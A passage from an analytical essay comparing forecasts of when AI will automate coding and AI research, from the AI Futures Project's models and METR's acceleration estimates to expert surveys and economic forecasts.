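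The date depends most on the speed of automation, and then on how steeply returns diminish. If going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated takes more than 37 times the effective compute, the median moves to 2036 or later. With steeply diminishing returns (a β of 0.9), it is 2034. Labor's share of research has little effect, because labor and compute both grow quickly in the model and either can drive progress.

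Nobody has measured the speed of automation well. To measure it, Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over several years, counting the tasks companies automate each year, or giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones. He also wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that there was hardly anything to test it against.

Although Kwa dropped time horizon, his model is closely related to the uplift method. It sets labor uplift at 1/(1 − *f*). With the S-curve he chose, uplift minus one is proportional to a power of effective compute, so uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals while effective compute grows steadily. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware. At that pace, Kwa's range for the speed of automation implies a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, with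 a middle value of about 9. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range.

It is therefore possible to go from one forecast to the other by changing one number at a time:

| Assumptions | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: uplift of 2 in August 2026, doubling time of 5 months, target of 20 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Start from an uplift of 1.5 in January 2026, within Kwa's range | 5.2 | March 2028 |
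| Lengthen the doubling time to about 9 months | 5.2 | January 2030 |
| Raise the target to 100, which is 99% of tasks | 7.6 | November 2031 |

The remaining months come from parts of Kwa's model that this calculation leaves out, such as slower growth in staff and compute after 2029. About half of the difference between 2028 and 2032 comes from the doubling time, nearly all of the rest comes from the harder milestone, and very little comes from replacing time horizon.

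### When three methods agree

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

It is a weak reason because the same three people chose every input, and anyone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 will find some thresholds more natural than others. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for uplift.

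The methods also share most of their evidence. All three use the same model and the same assumptions about compute and research. Programmers get more uplift from AI that can do longer coding tasks, and companies pay for that uplift, so coding agents contribute to all three trends. Epoch AI found that growth in both its capabilities index and METR's time horizons sped up with reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. If part of that improvement came from a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning, all three methods would still agree with each other but give dates that are too early.

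In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model and the same three methods but reached different medians for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their ranges differed even more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until 2070.

The choice of tasks within coding can matter as much as the choice between coding and revenue. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on programming tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources as on METR's tasks, but only a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the time horizon doubles every four months, using the easily checked tasks instead of METR's would make the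 forecast date 17 months earlier, and using the company tasks would make it four to six months later.

### A five-year move with the same reference domain

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project did the opposite of the August update by rebuilding the model and keeping time horizon as its anchor. This moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, though *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the change in the forecasters' own median for full coding automation as three to five years.

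Several changes contributed:

- The new model has AI speeding up research much less before it can do all the coding. This accounts for most of the move.
- It handles future growth in compute and staff in more detail. Shortages of chips, money, energy or recruits can slow that growth and delay the coder.
- It ties time horizon to effective compute and lets later doublings become easier or harder. The old model had done this more crudely.
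- New evidence about AI had a smaller effect than the changes to the model.

Lifland's own forecast was later than the new model's, as it had been with the old model. With his inputs, the old model's output was December 2028, but he had expected 2030, so he had anticipated part of the correction before anyone built the better model.

The milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the weaker Automated Coder, so comparing the old date with the new model's date would understate the delay.

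Three months later, much of the move had reversed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. After adopting METR's revised tasks and adding new models, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

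### Grading the original scenario

The AI Futures Project has also measured progress against *AI 2027* itself. The forecasters compare each of the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and calculate a pace, where 100% means progress is on schedule and 50% means it is half as fast as predicted. They then stretch the rest of the scenario's timeline to match that pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They had raised the estimate to around 75% by July 2026, based on further data, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

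The estimated pace of progress relative to the scenario depends on how one averages the predictions. In the February grading, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, while taking the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category. An event that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would come after 36 months at 58% of the scenario's pace and after 25 months at 84%.

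An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that by the end of September 2025 progress was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario had appeared only in April, so about five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is a pace of about 83%, within the range that the forecasters later gave.

Uplift, or how much AI was helping, was further behind schedule than the other measures. The forecasters had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start, so some of the shortfall comes from a mistaken starting point rather than slow progress. They also consider the scenario less accurate for mid-2026 than for early 2026, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

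In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace could therefore be close to what they had expected on average. The grading is still the best test in this group of methods, because the forecasters published the predictions before they knew the answers. But it tests only the path so far, and the scenario's largest claims are about what happens after AI can do all the coding.

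### From extrapolation to measured acceleration

In November 2026 the forecasters changed their evidence again. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, as METR estimated, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

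Lifland and colleagues had not expected this speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, there was less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. They responded with several new forecasts of a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
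| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this AI soonest of the forecasters, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. All of the forecasters later came to think it would probably arrive during 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

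The surprise depends on which models METR compared. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With an acceleration of 1.4, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so this result would have been little surprise.

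METR had two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Public data are not enough to tell which is right. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR did disagree with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it said Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster research.

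### The main forecasts compared

Forecasts can also rest on people's judgment. The 2023 survey of AI academics gave 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of human-level AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability. An aggregate of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds by 2030.

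| Forecast | Milestone | Reference domain | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | Human brain | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks | Human brain and past research spending | 2043 |
| Davidson's model, re-run in 2025 | All cognitive tasks | The same, with newer AI data | 2030 |
| GATE | All cognitive tasks | Human brain and investment theory | 2034 |
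| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Time horizon | 2027 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Time horizon | 2032 |
| Kwa's model for METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research | Recent automation and software progress | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Uplift, revenue and time horizon | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Acceleration at Anthropic | 2027 |
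| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Human-level AI, under two definitions | Respondents' judgment | 2047 and 2116 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, 2025 | Human-level AI | Forecasters' judgment | 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | Economic growth of nearly 10% a year | Automation in the computer industry | 2040 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People no longer ahead of AI in many jobs | Electricity and other past technologies | 2075 or later |

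Few of these rows differ only in their reference domain. The forecasts that changed one thing at a time give a better idea of what each choice is worth:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift and revenue joined time horizon, April to August 2026 | Kokotajlo's milestone and most of his model | About 7 months earlier |
| Structure of the model, December 2025 | Time horizon and the superhuman coder | 4 to 5 years later |
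| Forecaster, from Kokotajlo to Lifland, August 2026 | Model, methods and milestone | 26 months later |
| Milestone, from Automated Coder to superhuman AI researcher, August 2026 | Kokotajlo's model and inputs | About a year later |
| Data and training requirement in Davidson's model | Its structure | 13 years earlier |

The seven months in the top row include the effect of new evidence, so the new anchors may have moved the date by more or less than that. The forecasters were also free to choose values for the new anchors that suited them. The small change shows that replacing one measure of AI progress with another need not move a forecast much, but someone who started from revenue and had never seen a time horizon might still have reached a different date.

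Davidson's brain-based forecast of 2043 is more than a decade later than most forecasts from coding, but this gap is weak evidence that changing the reference domain moves a forecast much. Most of the gap closed when newer data went into his model. The rest is small compared with the difference between the milestones, since his forecast is for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which is much harder to build than AI that can only program.

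Much of the gap between the economic forecasts and the AI Futures Project's also comes from their different milestones. Growth of 10% a year requires AI to have changed a large part of the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's date concerns many kinds of work outside AI companies. A superhuman coder in 2028 is compatible with both forecasts. They conflict with the AI Futures Project's only over what such an AI would do next.

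The academics' dates are harder to reconcile. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Even the earlier of the survey's two dates is about twenty years later, and different definitions probably can't explain a gap that large. The forecasters assume that no one deliberately slows AI down, and the academics answered in 2023, before most of the progress that the newer forecasts extrapolate. Newer data and a lower training requirement moved Davidson's date by 13 years, so newer evidence might close much of this gap too. The rest probably comes from how far each group will extrapolate AI's progress beyond the tasks where anyone has measured it.
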